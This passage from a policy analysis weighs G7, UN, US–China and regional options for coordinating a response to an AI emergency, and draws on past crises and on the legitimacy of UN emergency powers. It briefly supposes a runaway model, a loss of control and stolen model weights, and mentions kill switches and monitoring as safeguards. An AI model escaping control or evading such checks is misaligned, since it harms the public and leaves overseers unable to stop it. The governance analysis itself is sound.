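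Small groups find it easier to agree, as a rough calculation shows. If a plan needs unanimous support and each government independently has a 2 per cent chance of objecting, seven governments would all agree 87 per cent of the time (0.98⁷), but 193 governments would all agree only 2 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁹³).

Real governments do not decide independently, and the General Assembly can decide by majority vote, but on AI, UN members usually seek consensus. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), warns that seeking consensus pulls texts toward the lowest common denominator. Critics said the same of the 2024 summit that produced the Pact for the Future.

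Small groups have sometimes acted very quickly. On 8 October 2008, a little over three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, six central banks cut interest rates together. Each could act on its own authority, and their officials already knew one another.

The number of members matters much less for passing on a warning, because one office can send a message to 193 contact points almost as fast as to seven. The speed argument therefore supports using a small group to decide how to respond to a failing system, but not to warn the world about the failure.

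A warning can also contain dangerous details, such as how thieves copied a model's weights or which instructions get past its safeguards. Few governments would send those details to all 193 UN member states, some of which run hacking operations. Allies have practice handling such material; the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have exchanged intelligence for decades. The G7 has taken a small step toward similar sharing on AI. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, quotes a commitment to use the G7's cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing" in light of recent frontier models.

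But trust within the G7 is weaker than the secrecy argument assumes. The June order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, including citizens of allied countries. At the G7 summit that month, European leaders had to ask the United States for access to the latest models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The G7 Research Group adds that several members are now spending heavily to depend less on American technology. A government that withholds a model from its allies might also withhold details of how the model failed, although sharing a warning gives away much less than sharing the model.

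Most recipients would not need those details anyway. A hospital has to know which service to disconnect, but not how the intruder got in. Governments could split every alert into a sensitive part for a few specialists and a practical part for everybody.

### The UN's shortage of cash

The UN's regular budget, which pays for the Secretariat, is $3.45 billion for 2026. The United States must pay 22 per cent of it and China 20 per cent, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a Congressional Research Service report. Peacekeeping has a separate, larger budget.

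In May 2026 the UN's head of management, Catherine Pollard, warned member states that cash for the regular budget would last only until mid-August. The UN had ended 2025 with record arrears of $1.57 billion, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). An old rule made the shortage worse each year. When late payments forced the UN to underspend, it had to credit the unspent amount to its members, including money they had never paid, which reduced its income further the next year.

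On 30 June the General Assembly changed the budget rule for a four-year trial. The old rule would have required the UN to return $420 million, about 13 per cent of its 2026 budget, in January 2027. In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the organisation to a boat that could now reach the coast for repairs but was not strong enough to keep sailing. He still expected the money to run out by September.

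The United States then paid $725 million toward the regular budget in September, as The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) reports. That was nearly a full year's share, and it presumably kept the UN going. At the end of the month the United States still owed $4.26 billion, of which $1.31 billion was for the regular budget and the rest for peacekeeping. By 1 October, most members, 143 in all, had paid their 2026 dues in full, according to the UN Committee on Contributions' *Contributions received for 2026 for the United Nations Regular Budget* (2026). China pays, but extremely late, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026).

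The Secretariat has meanwhile cut 3,116 posts, and António Guterres has proposed a slightly smaller budget for 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). An emergency programme of contact desks and specialists would take less than 2 per cent of that budget, at the estimated $55 million a year given above. The risk that the money will not arrive is therefore a bigger obstacle than the amount. A night desk that closes in September for lack of cash could be worse than no desk if governments had relied on it and made no other arrangements. States that want such a desk would do better to pay several years' costs into a separate fund at the start.

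The UN's shortage of money is an odd reason to prefer a coalition led by the United States, which owes the UN more than any other member. India told the budget committee in October that one member owed more than 90 per cent of the regular-budget arrears, and only the United States owes that much. American critics have their own complaint. Schaefer (2026) testified to Congress that the United States must pay about $2.2 billion for 2026 but has the same vote in the General Assembly as countries that pay less than $40,000. This helps explain why an American government would prefer a group in which it has more influence. Whoever is to blame, a government planning for an emergency next year has to assume that the UN will be short of money.

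### What coalitions have built

The G7's main work on AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023. It produced a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The OECD later opened a reporting framework, in which companies publish answers to a standard set of questions about how they find and manage risks. An update in May 2026 added more data sources, and officials are encouraging companies to classify incidents with the OECD's existing taxonomy, according to Brookings. A shared taxonomy would help two countries recognise that they were seeing the same fault. But the framework is a questionnaire that companies fill in outside emergencies, and it does not require them to report a failure in progress.

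When Emmanuel Macron hosted the G7 summit in Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, he also invited the heads of leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined the talks on the last day (Arab News, *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day*, 2026). The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, calls the companies "quasi-diplomatic players". Such contacts could save hours in an emergency, when a president might need to reach the executive who knows whether a system is still running.

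The Évian summit produced less in writing. The discussions touched on incident sharing, supply chains and AI infrastructure, but the clearest commitments on AI concerned child safety. None of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process, which their ministers had updated a month earlier. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries, but next year's host can invite different guests or none.

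The group with the most relevant expertise is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, both in the G7, take part only through the EU, and China is not a member.

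The network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has since concentrated on working out how to measure what a model can do, and its members met again in Seoul in 2026. In a crisis, staff who have tested models together could compare results without first arguing about methods, but they have no common mandate to respond. The American institute's parent body, NIST (2026), says that the institute will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". Any national institute might do the same for its own country, and U.S. interests could include protecting an American company's reputation.

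Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, gained ten partners at its June 2026 summit, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. Its most concrete project is a system to certify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Records of where advanced chips went might help investigators look for computers able to run a stolen model, though that is not the project's purpose. Participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what the initiative had to offer and said many signatories mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

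Premier Li Qiang proposed China's World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, a year before its founding agreement. China presents it as a partnership to help countries build their own AI. The Brookings participants noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was more symbolic than likely to produce clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download.

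The case for coalitions therefore depends on what these groups could become. They have useful contacts, vocabulary and technical staff, but none of them requires members to report a failure or has published a plan for responding to one. It would be unfair to compare a hypothetical G7 crisis team with the UN as it is now, which lacks cash and has a hostile leading member.

### China's absence and rival alerts

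The G7's most obvious weakness is that China is not a member. If a service running in Shanghai failed, the G7 could not order its operator to do anything. Chinese models are also spreading in G7 markets, and Brookings reports that some firms choose them because American ones are less accessible or more expensive. A German company running a downloaded Chinese model is subject to German law, so the German government can order the company to stop. But the people who understand the model best are in China, and the government would need their help to find the fault.

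Rival groups could also miss a fault that a single group would have caught. Suppose a group sends an international alert after ten reports of the same fault, and twelve countries notice one. If six report it to an American-led group and six to a Chinese-led one, neither group receives enough reports to send an alert.

Conflicting alerts would be harder to deal with. An American-led group might tell its members to disconnect a Chinese model while the organisation in Shanghai declared the same model safe. A country without specialists couldn't judge which was right on technical grounds, so it would probably side with its allies. Officials in Beijing would suspect, perhaps correctly, that the warning was meant to help American companies sell their own products.

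Some duplication is still useful. Two teams that examine the same logs separately can catch each other's mistakes, and a second group gives countries an alternative if the first suppresses a report to protect a member. The harm comes from duplicate instructions and from reports that nobody combines. A shared register of reports would remove much of that harm, even if several groups continued to analyse them.

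Many measures a coalition might take don't depend on the obedience of states outside it. If the US government orders an American company to suspend a service, customers in Indonesia lose it whatever their government thinks. The common objection that outside states would not obey matters when a measure has to be carried out on their territory, such as deleting copies of a stolen model from servers in thirty countries. The G7 could put pressure on those governments, for example by threatening to withhold chips, but a threat may take weeks to work when the copies need to be deleted within hours.

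### Who coordinated in three past crises

Wilkinson and colleagues compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose these cases because the responses differed widely, and different people coordinated each one.

Central banks and finance ministries in the United States and Europe led the response to the financial crisis. They lent to banks, guaranteed deposits and debts, and bailed out failing institutions. Wilkinson and colleagues give several reasons why this worked. All the major economies were suffering at once, so each had an interest in helping. Officials understood how trouble spreads from bank to bank. The institutions already existed, and emergency powers let a small number of people make decisions.

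The response to the 2008 financial crisis is the best precedent for a small coalition, but it does not favour the G7 in particular. Leaders turned to the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, as the main forum for the world economy. They also replaced a loose body of regulators with the stronger Financial Stability Board, which still coordinates work on financial risks. Managing the crisis took a few central banks in the first weeks and a broader group during the years of reform that followed. Even that group left out most poor countries, which had little influence on the new rules although the crisis had harmed them too.

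In a single day in May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It encrypted files at more than a third of the trusts in England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Private security firms and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the initial response, mostly through informal contacts. By that evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by registering a web address that the software checked before it ran.

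No international institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure, and the attack led to little international governance. It is therefore better evidence for networks of specialists who already trust one another than for the UN or the G7. Stopping it also took a good deal of luck. Microsoft had published a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier, and the attackers had in effect left an off switch that anyone could buy. An AI agent that found new ways into systems as it went might have no such switch.

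The paper's example of failure is COVID-19, when governments acted separately despite the World Health Organization's plans. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the failure on disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, competition for vaccines and the organisation's weakness before the pandemic.

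The pandemic is evidence against relying on a UN agency without power or money, but coalitions did not make up for that agency's weakness. In March 2020 the foreign ministers of the G7, whose members are all allies, failed to issue a joint statement because the United States insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". Much the same quarrel held up the Security Council for months.

Three cases cannot prove much, especially since the paper is mainly about which crises lead to lasting rules, not who contains them best. Still, its conditions for success are worrying because an AI emergency might not meet them. A banking collapse hurts every major economy, and no single country is to blame. A runaway model would have a known developer and home government, the harm might fall mostly on other countries, and the cause might be disputed for weeks. In these respects, an AI emergency could look more like COVID-19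 than the financial crisis, whichever institution was in charge.

### The Chatham House recommendations

Wilkinson and colleagues would prefer states to agree on AI governance before a crisis, but they see no prospect of this while the United States and China compete. They instead advise preparing the people and procedures that officials would turn to first in a crisis.

They want governments to give AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis, and the funding to carry them out, so that the institutes do more than test models and publish findings. They think the international network of institutes is the obvious place to base their proposed teams of allied experts. But the network had dropped "safety" from its name and shifted its focus toward measurement about three months before the paper appeared, so its members would have to reverse that shift.

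Some recommendations are technical. Developers would build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it begins to produce certain dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which shut it down or pause it. Outside monitors could watch public AI services for unusual patterns of behavior, much as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm's books. The paper calls this monitoring insufficient because it would miss anything that happened inside a laboratory.

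Companies hold most of the information that governments would need. The paper recommends that they set up emergency channels to governments and, through industry associations, to each other and their suppliers. If competition makes a company reluctant to share, it could send anonymised or combined reports. These would show that a problem was widespread, but officials could not order a company to act on a report that did not name it.

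The paper also recommends joint exercises and joint investigations into who or what caused a crisis. For poorer countries, it suggests regional crisis hubs and shared facilities where specialists could examine evidence. Allies could arrange most of the other measures at a conference, but the hubs would depend on states outside the usual alliances.

### Mixed designs

A small, capable group can respond quickly to an emergency and leave another body to inform everyone else. In one mixed design, a small technical team acts first and must then notify the UN. If thieves stole a model from an American company, the company would call CAISI, and specialists from allied institutes would study the theft in secret. The United States would order any measures needed at home. Within a fixed number of hours, the team would send a UN desk the practical part of the alert, such as which internet addresses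 to block, and the desk would pass it to every country's contact point.

This design keeps the coalition's speed, secrecy and control over American systems. Other states have no say in the first decision, but they learn of it while they can still protect themselves. The UN desk could also collect reports from all sides, which would deal with the problem of twelve reports being split between two groups. The desk would need few staff and no power to give orders, so the UN's weaknesses would do less damage.

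The main risk is that the team would notify late or not at all. Article 51 of the UN Charter already imposes a similar duty. States may defend themselves against an armed attack before the Security Council acts, but they must "immediately" report what they do to the Council. The Charter sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report, and states have not always reported. An AI agreement should define exactly when the duty to notify begins. It could begin when a company first tells any government of a suspected loss of control, because officials can no longer claim they didn't know.

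The direct channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has a clear precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow created after the Cuban missile crisis. It is the only one of these designs in which the two governments able to stop most frontier systems talk to each other first. But they would probably share very little secret information, and everyone else would depend on them to pass on warnings.

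A hotline also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Chatham House paper points to middle powers such as Singapore, Switzerland and Qatar, which could offer neutral venues when the United States and China are not speaking to each other. A third country could also hold a copy of the contact list and relay messages, though that would take longer.

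Regional bodies have nearly the opposite strengths. An African or South-East Asian hub could gather reports in local languages, keep a few specialists on call and advise governments that cannot afford their own. It could not shut down a model in Virginia or Shanghai, and its members may not trust one another with secrets. The EU is a partial exception because it can regulate companies that sell in its large market. Several hubs would also need a common register, or they would repeat the problem of divided reports on a larger scale.

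A body for one sector can sometimes do better than a regional one. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The Board's members include American and Chinese authorities, which already exchange confidential information about banks. If an AI failure froze payments, the Board could bring together the right officials without a new treaty. It could not help hospitals if the same model was also causing errors in patient care.

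| Design | Control over the failing system | Speed | Secret information | States outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 alone | Strong for American systems, weak for Chinese ones | High once a crisis team exists | Shared among allies, with some distrust | No right to a warning |
| Technical team with a duty to notify the UN | As for the G7 | High | Stays within the team | Early warning, no say in the first decision |
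| US–China channel | Strong for most frontier systems | High if both sides answer | Very little shared | Depend on the two powers |
| Regional hubs | Weak, except for the EU | High for local faults | Varies with trust in the region | Included within each region |
| Financial Stability Board | Strong over banks, indirect over AI developers | High for financial shocks | Existing confidential exchanges | Most poor countries are absent |

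Governments could combine several of these designs. One speaker in the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra. In that role, the UN would keep the register of reports, pass on alerts and point out when two groups were giving opposite instructions. Participants doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving downloadable models and the reporting of risks to the financial system.

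The technical team could start before the two powers agree on anything. Its British, Japanese, Kenyan and other members could promise to notify a UN desk of failures on their territory, and test the arrangement with small incidents. If the United States did not make the same promise, the arrangement would not cover failures at most of the leading laboratories. It could still help with a breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, by warning other countries once the Australian government knew.

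## Whether a United Nations role adds legitimacy and restraint

Truby's last reason for choosing the UN is that it "adds legitimacy and constraint". These are separate claims, because governments may trust an institution that nobody can stop, and a court may tightly control an agency that the public despises.

### Three meanings of legitimacy

A UN body can be legitimate in three senses. It may have legal authority, meaning that a treaty gives it the power to act. It may be accepted in practice, meaning that governments and the public believe in its right to lead and so tend to follow it. Or it may have a moral right to rule, meaning that people ought to follow it whatever they believe.

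Suppose a UN coordinator asks every country to block an AI service for six hours. No treaty obliges anyone to comply, so the coordinator lacks legal authority. If a hundred governments comply because they trust the office, it has considerable acceptance. Neither fact determines whether the other ninety-three are wrong to refuse.

Supporters of the UN often confuse these meanings. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) called the UN the only global body with the legitimacy to convene the world's governments on AI and the ability to guarantee whatever they agree. The claim about convening is plausible if legitimacy means acceptance, since governments do attend when the UN invites them. But most UN bodies cannot guarantee an agreement, because they cannot enforce anything.

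In their influential paper *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane define legitimacy in the moral sense as the right to rule. An institution has this right if it is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if the people subject to those rules have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that don't depend on what a particular rule says. For example, a club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a silly one.

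Reasons of this kind are especially useful in an emergency, when an official who receives an alert cannot immediately check whether it is sound. If the sender is legitimate, the official has a reason to act before checking. Buchanan and Keohane also insist that legitimacy requires less than justice. People disagree about what a fully just institution would look like, and if they all refused to accept anything less, they would lose the benefits of coordinating through the imperfect institutions they have.

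### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of an institution's legitimacy. The first is state consent, which is met if states created the institution by the proper legal procedure. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent might still protect weak countries from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that it would also let tyrannies deny legitimacy to valuable institutions, and that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating them.

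The consent of democratic states is a better test but still not enough. A small democracy can hardly refuse to join the World Trade Organization, so its consent is not fully voluntary. Voters also have very little control over officials who are separated from them by a long chain of delegation. Democratic governments answer to their own voters, who may not care what happens to foreigners.

The remaining candidate, global democracy, would give everyone an equal say, but no worldwide political community or institutions exist to make it work. The essay *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* also argues that having their interests affected by an institution does not by itself give people a claim to global democracy, because countries do not yet depend on one another deeply enough.

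In place of these tests, Buchanan and Keohane propose what they call the Complex Standard, which has five main requirements:

1. Democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to the institution, though a few may stay out.
2. The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security.
3. It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
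4. Its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and stated goals.
5. It gives outsiders the information they need to judge all this, and lets them challenge its goals and the question of whom it answers to.

The middle three requirements are matters of degree. An institution's claim grows stronger the more of them it meets, and people may reasonably support one that falls short if the alternative is bad enough. Openness is especially important to the standard because outsiders can seldom see directly whether an institution performs well. If it withholds the evidence, they can infer that it probably performs badly.

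### Four bodies compared

The General Assembly does well on consent and openness. Nearly every democracy belongs to it, and anyone can read its debates and most of its votes. The usual objection is to one state, one vote, which gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and gives unelected rulers the same weight as elected ones. Buchanan and Keohane's argument supports much of this objection. A dictator's vote does not show that the country's people agree, so a resolution that passes with 150 votes has less moral backing than one would infer from the count.

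But an unelected government may still control the hospitals and servers that an AI emergency affects, and its people need warnings as much as anyone, which is a reason to include it. The Assembly's larger problem is the third requirement. It would manage an emergency poorly because it is slow and can only make recommendations. It is better suited to approving procedures in advance for others to use.

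The Security Council has the most legal authority of any UN body, but its moral authority is much weaker. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the Council's legitimacy is damaged if the way it makes decisions leaves it unable to achieve one of its own chief goals, stopping mass violations of human rights. A similar argument applies to AI, since the United States and China could each veto action against their own companies. Defenders of the veto say it keeps the great powers in the organisation and prevents the UN from going to war with one of them. That is a good reason to keep the Council, but it doesn't make the Council impartial.

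The Council's record on the fourth requirement is mixed too. In the 1990s its Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq sell oil, under UN control, to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and more than half of the companies in the programme paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. For Buchanan and Keohane, the most damning charge is that neither the Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures.

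A technical agency, such as the World Health Organization or a future UN desk for AI alerts, could score best of the four. Its task is narrow, so outsiders can check whether its warnings were timely and correct. The US departure from the WHO weakens that agency's claim to democratic consent but does not destroy it, because the standard allows for a few absences. An agency can also be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which is highly accountable, but to its largest donors. An AI desk that depended on companies for money and engineers would run a similar risk. Nur Laiq of New York University argues in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *ReGroup* that the UN should work with the technology industry under strict rules on transparency and conflicts of interest, so that companies do not capture the UN.

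The G7's members are all democracies, which gives it an advantage over any universal body on the first requirement. That advantage disappears when its decisions affect outsiders, because a voter in Ohio has no reason to punish a president for an outage in Jakarta. The G7 also has no charter and few published procedures that anyone could use to check its conduct. These weaknesses matter little while each member regulates its own companies, which it already has the legal authority to do, but they would matter if the G7 began telling Indonesia which services to block.

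Chesterman and Hall say that the UN's dialogue on AI, unlike any club, gives every country a seat. Yet they would let a coalition start their proposed AI agency and build "legitimacy over time". These positions are consistent under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which judges an institution partly by how it performs and responds to criticism. Truby's claim about legitimacy is therefore partly right. The UN's name brings acceptance from the start, especially among states that no coalition would invite, but whichever UN body got the job would have to earn the moral right to direct anyone through its conduct.

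### Emergency powers without an emergency constitution

Those who expect a UN role to add restraint assume that the UN would restrain those who use extraordinary powers. But the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen has studied cases in which international organisations, including UN bodies, took on such powers themselves.

*International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) holds that an organisation exercises emergency powers when it widens its own discretion and justifies this as necessary to deal with an exceptional threat. It widens its discretion both by escaping the checks of other institutions and by intruding on the rights of the states or people it governs. This can happen without anyone formally declaring an emergency. The paper distinguishes these sudden "authority leaps" from mission creep, in which officials expand their work gradually and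 hope that member states won't notice.

His article describes three leaps. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council made law for the whole world. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the WHO issued travel warnings without authorisation. In the euro crisis, the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund (the Troika) set detailed conditions for lending to indebted states. By 2015, the Troika's terms for Greece let it review, and potentially veto, any economic bill before the Greek parliament.

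Most countries have constitutional rules about who may declare an emergency and what the government may then do. International organisations rarely have such rules, so they tend to take exceptional measures informally and deny that they are exceptional. Kreuder-Sonnen also argues that international organisations need at least the silent consent of their most powerful members to take these measures. A UN emergency power would therefore be more likely to restrain weak states than strong ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Truby hopes for.

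The article's cases show that this can happen in very different organisations, but not how often it happens, because Kreuder-Sonnen chose crises in which organisations did take new powers. He notes that in many other crises they did not.

### The terrorism sanctions lists

In 1999 the Security Council ordered states to freeze the Taliban's assets, and it soon extended the order to al-Qaeda and its associates. A committee of the fifteen Council members decided whom to list. In the autumn of 2001 it listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and Al Barakaat, a Swedish foundation. The European Community then froze their money under its own regulation, and nobody told either of them what the evidence was.

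They went to court, and in 2005 the lower European court ruled that it could hardly review the regulation because the UN Charter takes precedence over European law. The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. According to its press release, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), the judges reviewed the European regulation that carried out the Security Council's resolution and did not claim to review the resolution itself. They held that every European measure must respect fundamental rights, including one that a UN decision requires.

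The court accepted that the authorities could freeze money without warning, because a warning would give the owner time to move it. But they had to give their reasons as soon as possible afterwards, so that the owner could challenge the freeze before a judge. The authorities had never given reasons, so the court annulled the freeze on the two claimants' funds. It kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could correct the procedure, since the freeze might turn out to have been justified.

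Governments had argued that judges should hold back because the UN now had a procedure for removing names from its sanctions list. The European Court of Justice called that procedure "still in essence diplomatic and intergovernmental". Any member of the committee could veto a removal. The listed person could request removal but could not take part in the proceedings, and the committee did not have to give reasons for refusing.

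European officials then sent Kadi a summary of the reasons for his listing and kept his money frozen, so he sued again. In July 2013 the court gave its final ruling in his favour, because the authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, almost eleven years after adding him.

Isiksel (2016), in *Fundamental rights in the EU after Kadi and Al Barakaat*, reads the 2008 judgment as an act of civil disobedience, provoked when the Security Council misapplied the basic principles of the international order. The comparison is apt, though the court said its ruling did not affect the resolution's standing in international law. In practice, European states could not fully obey both the Council and their own judges unless the Council changed its procedure.

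In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who gathers information about the case of a person on the sanctions list, speaks to that person and reports to the sanctions committee. In 2011 the Council gave the Ombudsperson's advice much more weight. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

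According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024), the first 100 cases to complete the new procedure ended in 70 removals from the list and 30 refusals. A removal does not prove that the original listing was wrong, because the Ombudsperson considers whether there is still good reason for it, and some people have since cut their ties with terrorists. Still, before 2009 the people who made those 70 requests would have had to rely on diplomats to plead for them.

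The safeguard covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and people on the UN's other sanctions lists have weaker procedures. The Ombudsperson's post was empty for almost a year in 2017 and 2018. The process is also slow. A later report from the UN Office of the Ombudsperson records 108 cases completed by the second half of 2024, or about eight a year. The list shows no sign of ending. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026) reports that the committee made these changes in August 2026, and everyone on the list remains subject to an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo under Chapter VII.

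### Why the Council kept its power to legislate

Less than three weeks after the September 2001 attacks, the Council also adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalise support for terrorists, freeze their funds and tighten border controls. There was no public debate. Colombia was on the Council at the time, and its deputy ambassador later recalled the mood: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" The Council had previously dealt with particular conflicts in particular places, but this resolution had no geographical limit and no end date. Part of it came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that most states had not ratified, so the Council imposed on them rules they had been free to refuse.

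When the Security Council prepared a similar resolution on weapons of mass destruction in 2004, Brazil, India, Pakistan and others objected that the Charter gave it no power to legislate. They won a few changes to the wording. The Council legislated again in 2014 and 2017, on people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist groups, and by 2014 few people other than academics objected. Any permanent member can veto a repeal, so a measure without an end date stays in force until all five are willing to let it end.

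Kreuder-Sonnen develops his theory in the book *Emergency powers of international organizations*, which compares six such cases from the Security Council, the EU and the WHO. He calls it a ratchet when an organisation keeps its emergency power and a rollback when critics force it to accept limits. In his summary of the book, *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations, he argues that the outcome depends on which side can persuade a wider audience that the power is or is not proportionate. This is affected by whether people still feel there is a crisis, whether the measures seem to work, and how badly they intrude on rights that nearly everyone recognises.

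The two Council cases fit the theory well. Resolution 1373 intruded mainly on the rights of states, and fear of terrorists with nuclear weapons was still strong in 2004. The sanctions lists froze named people's money without a hearing, and they were contested mainly between 2006 and 2012, when public fear had faded. The most powerful states wanted to keep both powers, so their wishes alone cannot explain why the two cases ended differently.

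Kreuder-Sonnen's emphasis on persuasion may understate the court's role. European judges gave the critics a good argument, but they could also stop the sanctions from working in one of the world's largest financial markets. Nobody had a comparable ability to block Resolution 1373. If so, a power shrinks when it depends on someone who can refuse to cooperate.

Either explanation helps predict which AI measures would be hard to remove. If the Council ordered states to cut off one named company, the company could afford good lawyers and would challenge the order in court, as Kadi did. If the Council ordered every state to monitor its data centres indefinitely, the burden would be spread across millions of people, none of whom would have much reason to sue. The second order would probably last longer, even though it might do more harm in total.

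### SARS and the health rules that followed

In November 2002 people in southern China began to fall ill with an unknown pneumonia, later named SARS. The WHO's rules, which dated from 1969, covered only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, and let the organisation publish information about an outbreak only if the affected government approved. The Chinese authorities at first denied that there was a problem, but the WHO learned of it from sources outside government.

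In March 2003 the WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, declared SARS a "worldwide health threat". From April the WHO advised travellers to postpone unnecessary trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, and it later extended the warnings to a total of ten areas in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Canada. It issued them without asking the governments concerned, and no rule gave it the power to do so. It also publicly rebuked China for withholding information, breaking its habit of never criticising members openly.

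During the SARS outbreak, the WHO could not force anyone to stay at home, but its warnings were hard to ignore. The affected governments protested, but they also worked to meet the WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings. The Washington Post later wrote that the organisation "gave orders that no one wanted to be the first to disobey". SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774 before health workers contained it.

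In the WHO's response to SARS, the three meanings of legitimacy are unusually easy to tell apart. The WHO had a great deal of acceptance and very little legal authority, although *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) notes that one scholar found a justification in the broad purposes of its constitution. Its moral case was good because it was protecting people from a danger that a member state had concealed. But its measures may have succeeded partly because SARS, though deadly, was not very contagious, and they might have failed against a virus that spread more easily.

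Governments nevertheless treated the response as a model. Talks on new health regulations had made little progress since the mid-1990s, but states completed them in 2005. The revised rules cover any serious threat to international health and give the director-general the power to declare an emergency. The director-general also chooses the members of the expert committee that advises on the decision. Under the rules, measures should be necessary, based on evidence and respectful of human rights, but states gave no outside body the task of checking this. In Kreuder-Sonnen's terms this was a ratchet, although states approved it openly and before the next crisis, and the Security Council never asked them for such approval.

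The next crisis, swine flu, exposed the weakness. On 25 April 2009 Margaret Chan, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the first emergency under the new rules. The WHO kept the names of all her advisers except the chair secret, to protect them from outside pressure. In early May it removed a reference to enormous numbers of deaths from its website's description of a pandemic, and on 11 June it declared swine flu a pandemic.

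That declaration had consequences well beyond the WHO's formal powers. Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts with drug companies to buy vaccines if a pandemic occurred. The WHO's announcement directly activated eleven of these contracts, and the governments had to buy large stocks that they did not use. The WHO did not publish its advisers' names until August 2010, when many turned out to have close ties to companies that had profited. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe held an inquiry and issued a scathing report. In 2011, a review panel convened by the WHO found no evidence of misconduct but criticised the secrecy. The WHO now names its advisers from the start.

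A non-binding declaration could acquire similar force in an AI emergency. Suppose twenty parliaments pass laws that let ministers suspend online services whenever a UN coordinator announces level 4 on an agreed scale. The coordinator would still have no power to give orders, but could widen the powers of twenty governments by rewording the published definition of level 4.

### How the UN's own powers could be limited

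A UN body can exercise emergency power with too few checks, as both the Security Council and the WHO have done. Whether it restrains itself or anyone else depends on the rules that states write for it. Truby seems to accept this when he says that states must "bind it to law with safeguards". But then the restraint comes from the safeguards, and a coalition could adopt many of the same ones.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest that one body should decide whether an emergency exists and another should choose the measures. Officials who want more power would then have to persuade somebody else that the danger is real. For AI, a standing panel of experts could declare the emergency and the coordinator could recommend measures. This would delay the response, perhaps by an hour if the panel had rehearsed. The coordinator could send warnings in the meantime, since they require no special power.

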